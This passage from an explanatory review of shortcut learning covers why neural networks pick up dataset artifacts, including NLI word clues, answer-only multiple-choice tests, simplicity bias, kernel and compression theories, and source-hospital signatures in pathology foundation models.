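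$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

If the error stays low all the way from one network to the other, the two share a basin, a connected region of good solutions. Networks from the same group tended to share a basin, but the error rose between networks from different groups, even on ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

The smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered set of words and relied on the first overlap rule, a crude shortcut. The larger group used syntax, but it tended to rely on the rule about complete grammatical units, which is a subtler shortcut. Runs that recognised duplicate questions also formed two groups. Those near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger group late in training, but those at the centre of either group did not move.

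A more recent experiment shows the same split on a much simpler task. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small networks to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. In 90 percent of the training examples, a network could get the answer by checking whether the largest number was odd or even. Of 30 runs of a two-layer network, 23 learned the true rule at some point in training and 7 never did. None of the 30 runs of the smallest one-layer network learned it. The one-layer networks therefore agreed completely because of their limits, not because what they had learned was correct.

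Agreement among a few runs is weak evidence, because many runs can learn a shortcut that others don't. If seven in ten runs learn a shortcut, five runs chosen at random will all have learned it about one time in six.

Requiring agreement among all the runs has a different drawback. The 100 BERT runs varied widely in their ability to tell who did what to whom, but all of them failed on passive sentences. This requirement would therefore keep the failure and discard the partial grasp of word order. However, HANS tests only behaviour, so the runs may all have represented word order in much the same way and differed in how far they used it.

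### Is every telltale word an artifact?

So far we have relied on common sense to decide which clues are artifacts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a general rule for tasks that require understanding language: any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. For a task with two labels, a dataset free of artifacts would satisfy

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every word } x_i.$$

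They start from the fact that context can reverse the contribution of almost any word. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. A competent reader works out the meaning from how the words combine. If "amazing" alone predicts the label, they argue, this shows how reviewers tend to choose words but doesn't show whether a machine understands the review.

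The argument assumes that we want to test understanding. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful clue if we only want to sort real reviews. The argument also assumes that single words are the right unit, a choice they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary.

To show how artifacts arise, they imagine a collector who starts with perfectly balanced data but discards some examples that seem unnatural. Suppose 100 reviews contain "amazing", half of them positive, and the collector discards each negative one with probability $r$. That leaves 50 positive and about $50(1-r)$ negative reviews, so the positive share is

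$$\frac{50}{50 + 50(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.2, the share is 56 percent. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not change the share, but it makes the bias easier to detect. With 100 reviews containing the word, the bias is about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance, but with 10,000 it is about 11. In SNLI, the same test flags many words that earlier studies had missed, including common words such as "for" and "to", which are associated with the neutral label.

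Hiring more annotators helps only if their habits differ. Personal quirks then tend to cancel out, but shared habits, such as those that come from the instructions, remain. Agreement among models has the same limitation.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that the rule treats very different correlations alike. Suppose reviewers happen to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the sentence positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does not. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

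The rule can also miss dependence. If half of all sentences are negated, "delicious" appears equally often in praise and complaints, so it predicts nothing by itself. Replacing it with "disgusting" would still reverse the meaning of each sentence. Eisenstein concludes that we can't identify harmful correlations without knowing the subject, and that almost no realistic dataset would satisfy the rule exactly.

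The objection seems right. Gardner and colleagues make exceptions for a few word pairs whose grammar nearly determines the answer. Their rule is a sensible standard for building a hard test, but it is too broad as a definition of an artifact. If many models learn that "amazing" signals praise, they have converged on part of what the word means.

### Multiple choice without the question

Researchers now give large language models a similar test, showing them the answer options of a multiple-choice question but not the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that prompted models beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 cases, and that larger models tended to do better. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 newer models on three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 answered 56 percent of grade-school science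 questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

These models had no special training for the test, but in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model specifically to pick the answer from the options.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Trained on the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
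| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |

GoldenSwag was supposed to be a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, an older benchmark on which the same method scored 87 percent. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU with wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, so some of its clues probably come from how that model writes. Before this training, the small model scored only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so a model doesn't automatically use every clue in the data.

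A high score without the question may also reflect real ability. Balepur and colleagues read 180 reasoning traces, the written steps that models produce before they answer, from models by Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. In some traces, the model relied on shallow clues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. On the science questions, these guesses matched the original question 83 percent of the time when the model then answered correctly, and 9 percent of the time when it answered wrongly. The traces may not fully reflect how the models reached their answers, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training.

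*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to audit benchmarks. It flags a question only if models can answer from the options without reconstructing the question. Because individual models vary, it takes a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

High scores on the same test don't show that models use the same clues. Experiments that change one clue at a time are more informative. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the length of the options while models could still see the question. Every model tested, from one with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o, scored higher when the correct option was longer and lower when one wrong option was longer. But when all the wrong options were longer, the models tended to choose the right one. They may therefore share a tendency to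 choose the option that differs in length from the others, rather than a preference for long options.

Hypotheses written by different language models also contain similar clues to their labels. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the SNLI writing task with three language models in place of crowd workers, and classifiers could again predict labels from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on the human ones in SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing shares some patterns.

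## Simplicity bias and why networks pick the features they do

Networks also learn to rely on single words such as "nobody", so redundancy can't be the whole reason they learn shortcuts. Many researchers offer a broader explanation, simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions and features rather than complex ones. Huh and colleagues count this bias among the reasons models converge.

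"Simple" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can describe a linear feature, which we can read from the input with a weighted sum and a cut-off, as we can with the average greenness of a photograph. It can describe a low-frequency function, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. It can also describe a rule that we can write down in few bits.

The three meanings of simplicity often agree, but not always. A weighted sum with a thousand arbitrary weights is linear but has a long description. A function that checks whether a binary string has an odd number of ones has a short description, but its answer flips whenever any digit changes, so it is neither linear nor low in frequency.

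Measuring the bias in large models is also difficult. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) object to a common measure, which tracks how much a network's output changes as one picture gradually blends into another, because a simple function with large outputs can score the same as a complex one. They instead use the ratio of the network's sensitivity to broad gradients in a picture to its sensitivity to fine detail. When they smoothed the operations inside one version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while the older measure stayed at about 0.31. But the ratio treats fine detail as complex by definition, so fur texture counts as complex, although other researchers treat it as a typical easy shortcut.

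### Ignoring half of the picture

The best-known demonstration of simplicity bias is *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). The researchers stacked a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Each of the two digits, 0 and 1, always appeared with its own kind of vehicle, so either half of the image was enough to predict the label.

The trained networks relied almost entirely on the digit. Their accuracy barely changed when the researchers shuffled the vehicles among the test pictures, but fell to about chance when they shuffled the digits. The networks could have learned the vehicles, as networks trained on vehicles alone do, but the digit had already brought the error close to zero. Combining several separately trained networks did not reliably correct this reliance on the digit.

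Simplicity mattered here, and because the two halves of the picture were the same size, the digit's advantage didn't come from covering more area.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work had often mixed together. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. If the feature is a number $z_i$ and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, its predictivity is

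$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \text{sign}(z_i)\big).$$

Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. To vary it, the researchers built inputs of 100 numbers by adding a shortcut feature $z_s$ to a core feature $z_c$:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c.$$

The vectors $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1, and the factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature appears.

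Hermann and colleagues count redundancy as a form of this amplification, and a short calculation shows why. If $k$ separate entries of the input each contain $z$, together they form a vector of length $\sqrt{k}\,|z|$, the same length as a single entry containing $\sqrt{k}\,z$. A fully connected network with random starting weights responds to both in the same way, so sixteen patches that show the same grass count as much as one patch with a signal four times as strong.

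When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. An ideal classifier would also make some use of a less predictive feature, so the researchers measured only how much more the networks relied on it than the ideal would. In one of the main tests, the core feature was right 90 percent of the time and the shortcut 85 percent, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong. By the rule above, that corresponds to about 4,000 copies, so this is an extreme case. The bias grew with the depth of the network and was small in linear networks.

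They then repeated the experiment with pictures. Each picture contained a circle, whose colour encoded the shortcut, and a square, whose colour encoded the core feature. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle when the circle was larger. With the circle four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less reliable than the square's. Every patch inside the circle shows its colour, so a larger circle also encodes the shortcut more redundantly.

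The Waterbirds benchmark gave similar results. The bird agreed with the label in 99 percent of the training pictures, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much faster than an ideal classifier's would. That accuracy rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed the background's colour, or deleted patches of background. Deleting patches is the most direct test of redundancy, because it leaves the type of background and its correlation with the label unchanged.

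Hermann and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues in which a conflicting texture filled both the object and the background. As the background texture faded, models classified by shape more often. This supports Burgert and colleagues' criticism of the style-transfer pictures.

### Small cues and spread-out cues

Availability doesn't depend only on area. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) found that networks don't ignore tiny cues. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and added a cue to 30 percent of the training pictures. In one version, the cue was a red or blue line three pixels long in the upper left corner of a 1,024-pixel picture. In the other, it was a faint mask of random noise over the whole picture, with a different mask for each class.

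The networks used both cues as shortcuts. They did very well when a cue matched the class, and poorly when the researchers put it on pictures of the opposite class. The other 70 percent of the training pictures had no cue, so the networks also had to learn something about the objects.

The line and the mask differ greatly in size, but both are easy to detect. The researchers trained a second network with only one small convolutional layer and a linear classifier. It learned to classify the pictures that contained a cue, but few of the others. The researchers used its confidence in each picture's correct label to predict whether the picture contained a cue, and were right 91.5 percent of the time for the line and 90.4 percent for the mask. Always answering "no cue" would be right 70 percent of the time.

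*MiMu* (2025) provides weak evidence for an effect of area. Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared backgrounds with watermarks in ImageNet pictures and report that a large vision network relied more on backgrounds, as we would expect if area mattered. However, their watermarks varied in font, size and position, so they were also harder to learn than the fixed line. The main results are hard to reconcile with the claim too, because a network trained on pictures with both cues scored 77.1 percent on the test with random backgrounds and 73.6 percent on the test with random watermarks.

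Simplicity and redundancy therefore overlap without being the same thing. The entries below combine these experiments with the geometry of the cues.

| Cue | Do most patches reveal it? | Can a network learn it easily? |
|---|---|---|
| Grass or a colour tint | Yes | Yes |
| Three-pixel line in a fixed corner | No | Yes |
| Faint noise mask | Probably only weakly | Yes |
| Animal's outline | No | Less easily |
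| Scrambled message in every patch | Yes, in information theory | No |

Repeating a cue makes it easier to extract, as long as each copy is readable. A cue that always appears in the same form and place can be just as easy to extract without repetition.

### Why easy features come first

A training step on one photograph also changes the network's output for other photographs. The neural tangent kernel measures this side effect:

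$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for photograph $x$, and the gradient lists how that output responds to each weight. The kernel is large when the same weights affect both outputs, as they might for two photographs of pasture. In an extremely wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, so we can predict what the network will learn and how fast.

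To do so, we arrange the values of $K$ for all pairs of training photographs in a matrix. An eigenvector $v_i$ of this matrix is a pattern of outputs across the photographs that the matrix rescales by a factor $\lambda_i$, its eigenvalue, without changing its shape. The continuous version of such a pattern is an eigenfunction. If the network minimises squared error, its remaining error along each pattern after time $t$ is

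$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t} \times \text{(initial error along } v_i).$$

Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore disappear from the error first.

Redundancy can raise an eigenvalue directly. Suppose each input contains the ground feature nine times and the animal feature once, each feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the two are uncorrelated across the photographs. In a linear network the kernel is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs, so the ground's eigenvalue is nine times the animal's. When training has removed 99 percent of the error that the ground can explain, it has removed only 40 percent of the error that the animal can explain.

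Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, consider redundancy across examples instead. They assume that the photographs form clusters, most of which share the shortcut, and prove that in a linear network the features of larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. In their theory the shortcut also keeps its advantage after training ends. If the clusters' centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight on cluster $k$ has size

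$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{V + \pi_k m_k^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples, $m_k$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and $V$ is the average variance within clusters.

When both centres are at distance 1 and $V = 1$, a cluster with 47.5 percent of the examples has a weight of 0.32 and one with 2.5 percent has a weight of 0.024, so the larger cluster has 13 times the influence. If $V = 0.01$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. The majority's advantage after training thus depends on $V$, which measures how much the photographs within a cluster differ from one another.

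Under different assumptions, Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks have no bias towards available features. They assumed very little variance within each class and varied the strength of the features instead of the number of examples. They did find a bias in networks with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a_i \mu_i$, where $a_i$ is availability and $\mu_i$ rises with predictivity. By that formula, the network becomes more sensitive to a feature that is right 85 percent of the time than to one that is right 90 percent of the time once the first is about 1.24 times as available, or has about one and a half times as many copies. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias, and the difference could be tiny near that threshold because it first appears in a ninth derivative.

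Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities. Labels based on the shortcut matched the leading eigenvectors better than the true labels did. The researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so it isn't very surprising that those labels were easy to learn. A cleaner test used handwritten digits with a patch in the corner. As the researchers enlarged the patch from one pixel to 49, the shortcut matched the leading eigenvectors more closely.

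### A proof for a network that learns its own features

The kernel account treats a network's features as nearly fixed, but real networks change their features during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) avoids this simplification. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

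Each input in their model is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone provides any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

At first the network's outputs are close to zero, and every example affects the weights about equally. The weights on the third number grow exponentially. Those for XOR grow at a similar rate but start smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. The network's answers soon just follow the third number.

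The network then becomes confident about the majority of examples, where the shortcut is right. Confident correct answers produce almost no error, so those examples stop changing the weights, and the network nearly stops learning XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100 percent on the majority and zero on the exceptions. This happens even when there are enough examples for the network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

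Their proof requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$. In simulations with more exceptions, some neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. A simplified version of the theory suggests why. The shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence in it matches its accuracy, $1-\lambda$, and the exceptions continue to produce errors that only XOR can remove. The XOR weights then grow at a rate proportional to

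$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

If the share of exceptions falls from 20 percent to 0.2 percent, this rate falls by a factor of about 18.

The networks that learned XOR also retained the shortcut, and they encoded the two in separate groups of neurons. A network that contains an artifact may therefore have learned the core feature as well.

### How many examples a shortcut survives

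Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice between features in terms of description length. Imagine that we want to send someone the labels for $N$ photographs they already have. We first send a rule $p$ for predicting labels, then enough information to correct its mistakes. The expected length of the message is

$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\big],$$

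where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The theory predicts that a network will learn whichever rule makes the total shortest.

Suppose that "grass means cow" takes 10 bits and is right 95 percent of the time, and that a perfect rule based on the animal takes 1,000 bits. Correcting the shortcut costs 0.2864 bits per photograph, and the perfect rule needs no corrections. The two messages are equally long when

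$$10 + 0.2864\,N = 1000,$$

or after about 3,460 photographs. Beyond that, the perfect rule is cheaper. If the shortcut is right 99.9 percent of the time, corrections cost only 0.0114 bits per photograph, and it remains cheaper until about 87,000.

The number of exceptions matters more than the size of the dataset. The first case has about 173 exceptions at the point where the preferred rule changes, and the second has about 87. If a dataset has no exceptions, the shortcut is the preferred rule at any size.

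More data can also favour a worse rule. Suppose some photographers mislabel their pictures, so that the animal rule matches only 99 percent of the recorded labels. A third rule, which also memorises thousands of photographers' watermarks, takes 20,000 bits and matches 99.9 percent. The grass rule gives the shortest total description of the labels up to about 4,800 photographs, and the animal rule does from there to about 274,000. After that the watermark rule does, but it will fail on pictures by new photographers.

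Marty and colleagues tested both transitions by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable cue, and a column of pixels at the edge contained a watermark from a large bank of patterns. The networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to the digit's shape when they had more. When the watermarks were informative, reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data, after which the networks switched to the watermarks. Making the colour less reliable reduced the amount of data needed for the first switch, and enlarging the bank of watermarks increased the amount needed for the second.

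Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is impressive, but the researchers estimated $L(p)$ from how many examples a network needed to learn each cue by itself, so their measure of simplicity is largely a measure of how easy the cue is to learn. The theory uses these estimates to predict what happens when the cues compete. It assumes that a network uses one cue at a time, but the real networks switched gradually and used a mixture of cues near the switching points.

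Redundancy doesn't appear in the formula. It may affect $L(p)$, since repeated cues are faster to learn, but the experiments did not vary repetition separately.

### Training objectives that favour redundancy

For a classifier, redundancy is at most a help in finding features that predict the label. Some methods that train without labels favour it much more directly. In contrastive learning, a network receives two random crops of the same picture and has to give them similar representations, while giving crops of other pictures different ones. A common version of the objective for crops $i$ and $j$ of the same picture is

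$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(r_i, r_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(r_i, r_k)/\tau)},$$

where $r_i$ is the representation of crop $i$, $\text{sim}$ measures similarity, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the objective separates close matches from distant ones. The sum runs over all the other crops in the batch.

Any feature that is visible in both crops and differs from picture to picture lowers this error. Such a feature is close to a redund, except that the parts are large overlapping crops. In a photograph of a cow, one crop may miss the cow, but both will usually contain grass.

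*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SimCLR, identifies an even easier cue. Crops of the same picture tend to have similar colours, so a histogram of pixel values can be enough to match them. The researchers prevented this by randomly changing the colours of each crop, and the resulting representations were much better for recognising objects. In effect, this removed one kind of redundancy from the data, though it would leave the texture of the grass intact.

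In an earlier task, the shortcut came from the camera lens. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), Doersch, Gupta and Efros trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches from the same photograph. They hoped it would have to recognise objects, since knowing that an ear belongs above a snout helps to place the two. But lenses bend different colours by slightly different amounts, and this flaw, called chromatic aberration, shifts the colour channels relative to one another. The shift depends on the distance and direction from the centre of the picture, so the network could use it to locate each patch and solve the task without recognising any objects.

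The researchers had already left gaps between patches so that the network could not match lines across their edges. They discarded or altered colour information to deal with the aberration. As with the knee X-rays, removing one cue did not guarantee that the network would learn the intended one.

### When networks move past a shortcut

Despite simplicity bias, networks don't always rely on the easiest feature. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that taking larger steps during training makes networks rely more on core features. The effect appeared in several architectures and datasets, including some in which only 2.5 percent of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. According to the researchers, large steps make a network very confident in its wrong answers on these exceptions, and those confident mistakes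 produce large corrections.

Chou and Hoang found a related effect in the networks that had to tell whether a sum was odd or even. The networks were more likely to learn the true rule when the shortcut was right more often. When it was right in half the training examples, and so carried no information, none of the 30 two-layer networks learned the true rule. At 70 percent, 13 did, and at 90 percent, 23 did.

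They suggest that the shortcut saturates, meaning that the network almost perfectly fits the examples that agree with it, and those examples stop affecting training. The exceptions then dominate the gradient. At the end of training with the 90 percent shortcut, the exceptions produced gradients about 17 times as large as the other examples. The same process suppresses XOR in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, but here enough exceptions remain to drive further learning.

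The effect depends on the network's capacity. Ten of the 30 smallest one-layer networks learned the true rule when the shortcut was uninformative, but none did when it was 90 percent predictive. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the two-layer networks learned the rule at some point, but 15 of them later lost it. The tasks were small and artificial, and the researchers did not intervene on gradients to confirm their explanation.

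The evidence that longer training helps is weaker. In the XOR simulations, it helps when exceptions are common enough. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, claim more generally that a penalty on large weights gradually moves networks from shortcuts to real features. Their formula for how long this takes failed when they tested it on CIFAR-10 pictures with coloured borders added. The weakest penalties also gave the best accuracy on pictures without borders, 58 to 69 percent against 55 to 58 percent for moderate ones. A more useful result is that accuracy without borders fell as the border became a more reliable guide to the class. It was 78 percent when the border matched the class half the time, 58.5 percent when it matched 95 percent of the time, and 10 percent, no better than guessing, when it always matched.

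Across these experiments, networks stopped relying on a shortcut only when some training examples contradicted it. Larger steps or more training can increase the influence of those examples, but only if the training data contains them.

### Does simplicity track truth?

There is a good argument for trusting simple rules that fit a lot of data. At most 1,024 rules have a 10-bit description. If some of them are right no more than 90 percent of the time, the chance that any of these fits 200 random examples perfectly is at most $1024 \times 0.9^{200}$, or less than one in a million. A simple rule that fits perfectly is therefore very unlikely to do so by luck. The argument fails for 1,000-bit rules because there are far too many of them. Even for simple rules, the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source, so it doesn't extend to cows on beaches.

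Dagaev and colleagues argue that we should sometimes distrust simple solutions. Evolution took millions of years to solve object recognition and engineers took decades, so a trivial solution is probably too good to be true. In one of their tests, they trained a tiny network and a large one on coloured digits. The large network was slightly more accurate than the tiny one on new coloured digits (99.9 percent against 97.0 percent) but much less accurate on ordinary digits (38.4 percent against 61.7 percent). The tiny network's high accuracy on coloured digits was a sign that colour alone was nearly enough to solve the task.

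Their rule of thumb is reasonable for hard problems, but it isn't a general test. Chang and colleagues found that CLIP models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on data from new settings, including pictures from wildlife cameras, while models with a weaker bias were better at resisting direct adversarial attacks. In the experiments by Marty and colleagues, the reliable feature was more complex than colour but simpler than the watermarks, so a preference for simplicity was harmful in the comparison with colour and helpful in the comparison with watermarks.

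A simple rule that fits the data a network has seen is likely to reflect a real pattern in that data, as long as there are enough examples to rule out luck. Whether the rule is also true of the subject depends on how simple the artifacts are, and many of them, such as a colour tint or a mark in a fixed corner, are about as simple as features get.

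## Do independently trained models learn the same artifacts?

The best-documented case of separately built models learning the same artifact involves tissue slides. To diagnose cancer, a pathologist examines a thin slice of tissue that a laboratory has dyed and, increasingly, scanned. Laboratories cut, dye and scan tissue in slightly different ways, so each laboratory's slides have distinctive features unrelated to the patient's disease.

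### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Companies and universities have trained large general-purpose models on these slides for others to adapt to particular diagnoses. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 small patches of tissue. The patches came from five medical centres and five types of cancer, each in a different organ, with 100 patches for each available combination of centre and cancer type.

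For each patch, they found the 50 others whose representations were most similar to its own. Their robustness index compares two counts over all of these neighbours:

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same medical centre}}.$$

If the average patch had 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index would be 0.75. The model Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The five cancers make up the same shares of the collection as the five centres, so representations with no information about either would score about 1. The index therefore compares how strongly cancer type and centre influence which patches are neighbours, but doesn't measure how much a model has learned about either.

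Linear probes trained on Phikon-v2's representations identified the centre with 99.3 percent accuracy and the cancer type with 83 percent. Across all ten models, probes identified the centre with at least 93 percent accuracy.

The signature is redundant as well as shared, because the probe identified the centre from one patch at a time. Its error rate of 0.7 percent among five centres leaves at most 0.07 bits of uncertainty, down from 2.3 bits before we see the patch. Unlike the overlapping regions of the chest X-rays, these patches were separate crops, so a mark elsewhere on the slide could not have revealed the centre. The researchers left out blank patches, so the result applies only to patches with visible tissue.

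The signature also contributes to mistakes. De Jong and colleagues used a second classifier, which gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. When it misclassified a patch, they checked where the misleading neighbours, those with the wrong cancer type it had chosen, came from. They call the ones from the patch's own centre same-center confounders. They tested only breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied. If the centre made no difference, about one in five misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest ones did.

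Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 20 models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, the models' features identified the source hospital with 88 to 98 percent accuracy, and every model had robustness deficits. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had linked to healthy tissue.

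The new study also revised the index, which now runs from 0 to 1 and ignores neighbours that share both the diagnosis and the centre, since they don't show which of the two matters more. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, give the range of scores as 0.463 to 0.877 and note that models trained on more data tended to score higher.

### Where the shared signature comes from

Some of the information that identifies a hospital may be biological, because hospitals treat different patients, and some may identify individual specimens. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on nine prostate slides from nine patients. The models' features identified which slide a patch came from 81 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. All the slides came from the same hospital, so differences between hospitals can't explain this result. The cue could be an artifact,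 in the form of a slight variation in the dye, or the patient's own tissue.

The models' agreement also doesn't depend on shared training data. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 tissue models on patches of lymph node and identified the centre each patch came from with 91 to 100 percent accuracy. Features from a network trained on ordinary photographs also identified the centre with 91 percent accuracy. A network can therefore represent the signature without having been trained on tissue slides. Dyes and scanners change the overall look of an image, and a network that encodes appearance in enough detail will encode that change too.

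The models differ much more in how prominent the signature is. For each patch, Grisi and colleagues compared the distance to the nearest patches with the same diagnosis from other centres with the distance to the nearest patches with a different diagnosis from the same centre. The centre mattered at least as much as the diagnosis for 9 percent of patches in the best model and 99 percent in the worst. Four models that could all distinguish tumour from normal tissue about 97 percent of the time covered almost the whole range of typical scores on this comparison.

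On this measure, the network trained on photographs had a better median score than 11 of the 20 tissue models. Training on tissue may therefore make the signature more prominent. Many of the tissue models learn by matching different views of the same piece of tissue, and those views share a dye and scanner, just as two crops of a pasture photograph share the grass.

In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) found a similar spread among eight models on slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. They scored how far each model separated the slides by hospital. A score near 0 means the two groups overlap, and one near 1 means they form distinct clusters. The scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.686.

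### Attempts to remove the signature

De Jong and colleagues doubted that anyone could remove the signature from a finished model without introducing bias, because the parts of a representation that encode the centre probably overlap with those that encode disease. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) had also found the signature in several principal components, the main directions in which representations vary, so deleting one direction would leave much of it in place.

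Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, had more success by training ten existing models further. The average score on the revised index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model's combined ranking on three sets of medical tasks improved. The signature therefore doesn't seem to be an unavoidable part of representing tissue well.

Their analysis of Phikon-v2 also suggests that scanner differences are a cause. Before the extra training, patches from three hospitals that used the same scanner formed a single cluster, while two hospitals with other scanners each had their own. Afterwards, patches from different hospitals were mixed together and tumours were separate from normal tissue, even though the extra training data included none of these hospitals. The researchers work for a company that develops such models. Their method worked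 less well on some models, such as the older Phikon, which rose only from 0.48 to 0.63.

Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on using strongly altered images and also found fewer traces of the source dataset (*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*). BIFOLD reports that corrections after training can greatly reduce hospital-driven errors but do not eliminate them.

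### Camera traces in ordinary photographs

Ordinary photographs carry similar signatures. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to test whether 47 vision networks retain information about how a photograph was processed. They varied settings such as the strength of JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller. The probes could often recover the setting, even though people can barely see the difference, if at all. Networks trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, retained the most information about processing. In the best cases, probes identified compression, sharpening and resizing settings with more than 80 percent accuracy. Networks trained without labels or captions generally retained the least.

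To test for traces of the camera, the researchers covered the central 95 percent of each photograph, which left too little of the scene for networks to recognise the subject. They also used different photographers for training and testing. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11 percent of the time, but the manufacturer could be identified from every caption-trained network's output with more than 20 percent accuracy, and from some with more than 30 percent. The edge of the picture therefore contains a trace of the camera, but the manufacturer is far from redundantly encoded there, because most of the uncertainty about it remains.

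These traces can override the subject of a photograph. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then took one picture as a query and used each network to search a collection for the other picture of the same thing. One network was almost always right when the non-matching pictures came from a different type of camera than the query, but its accuracy fell below 85 percent when they came from the same type.

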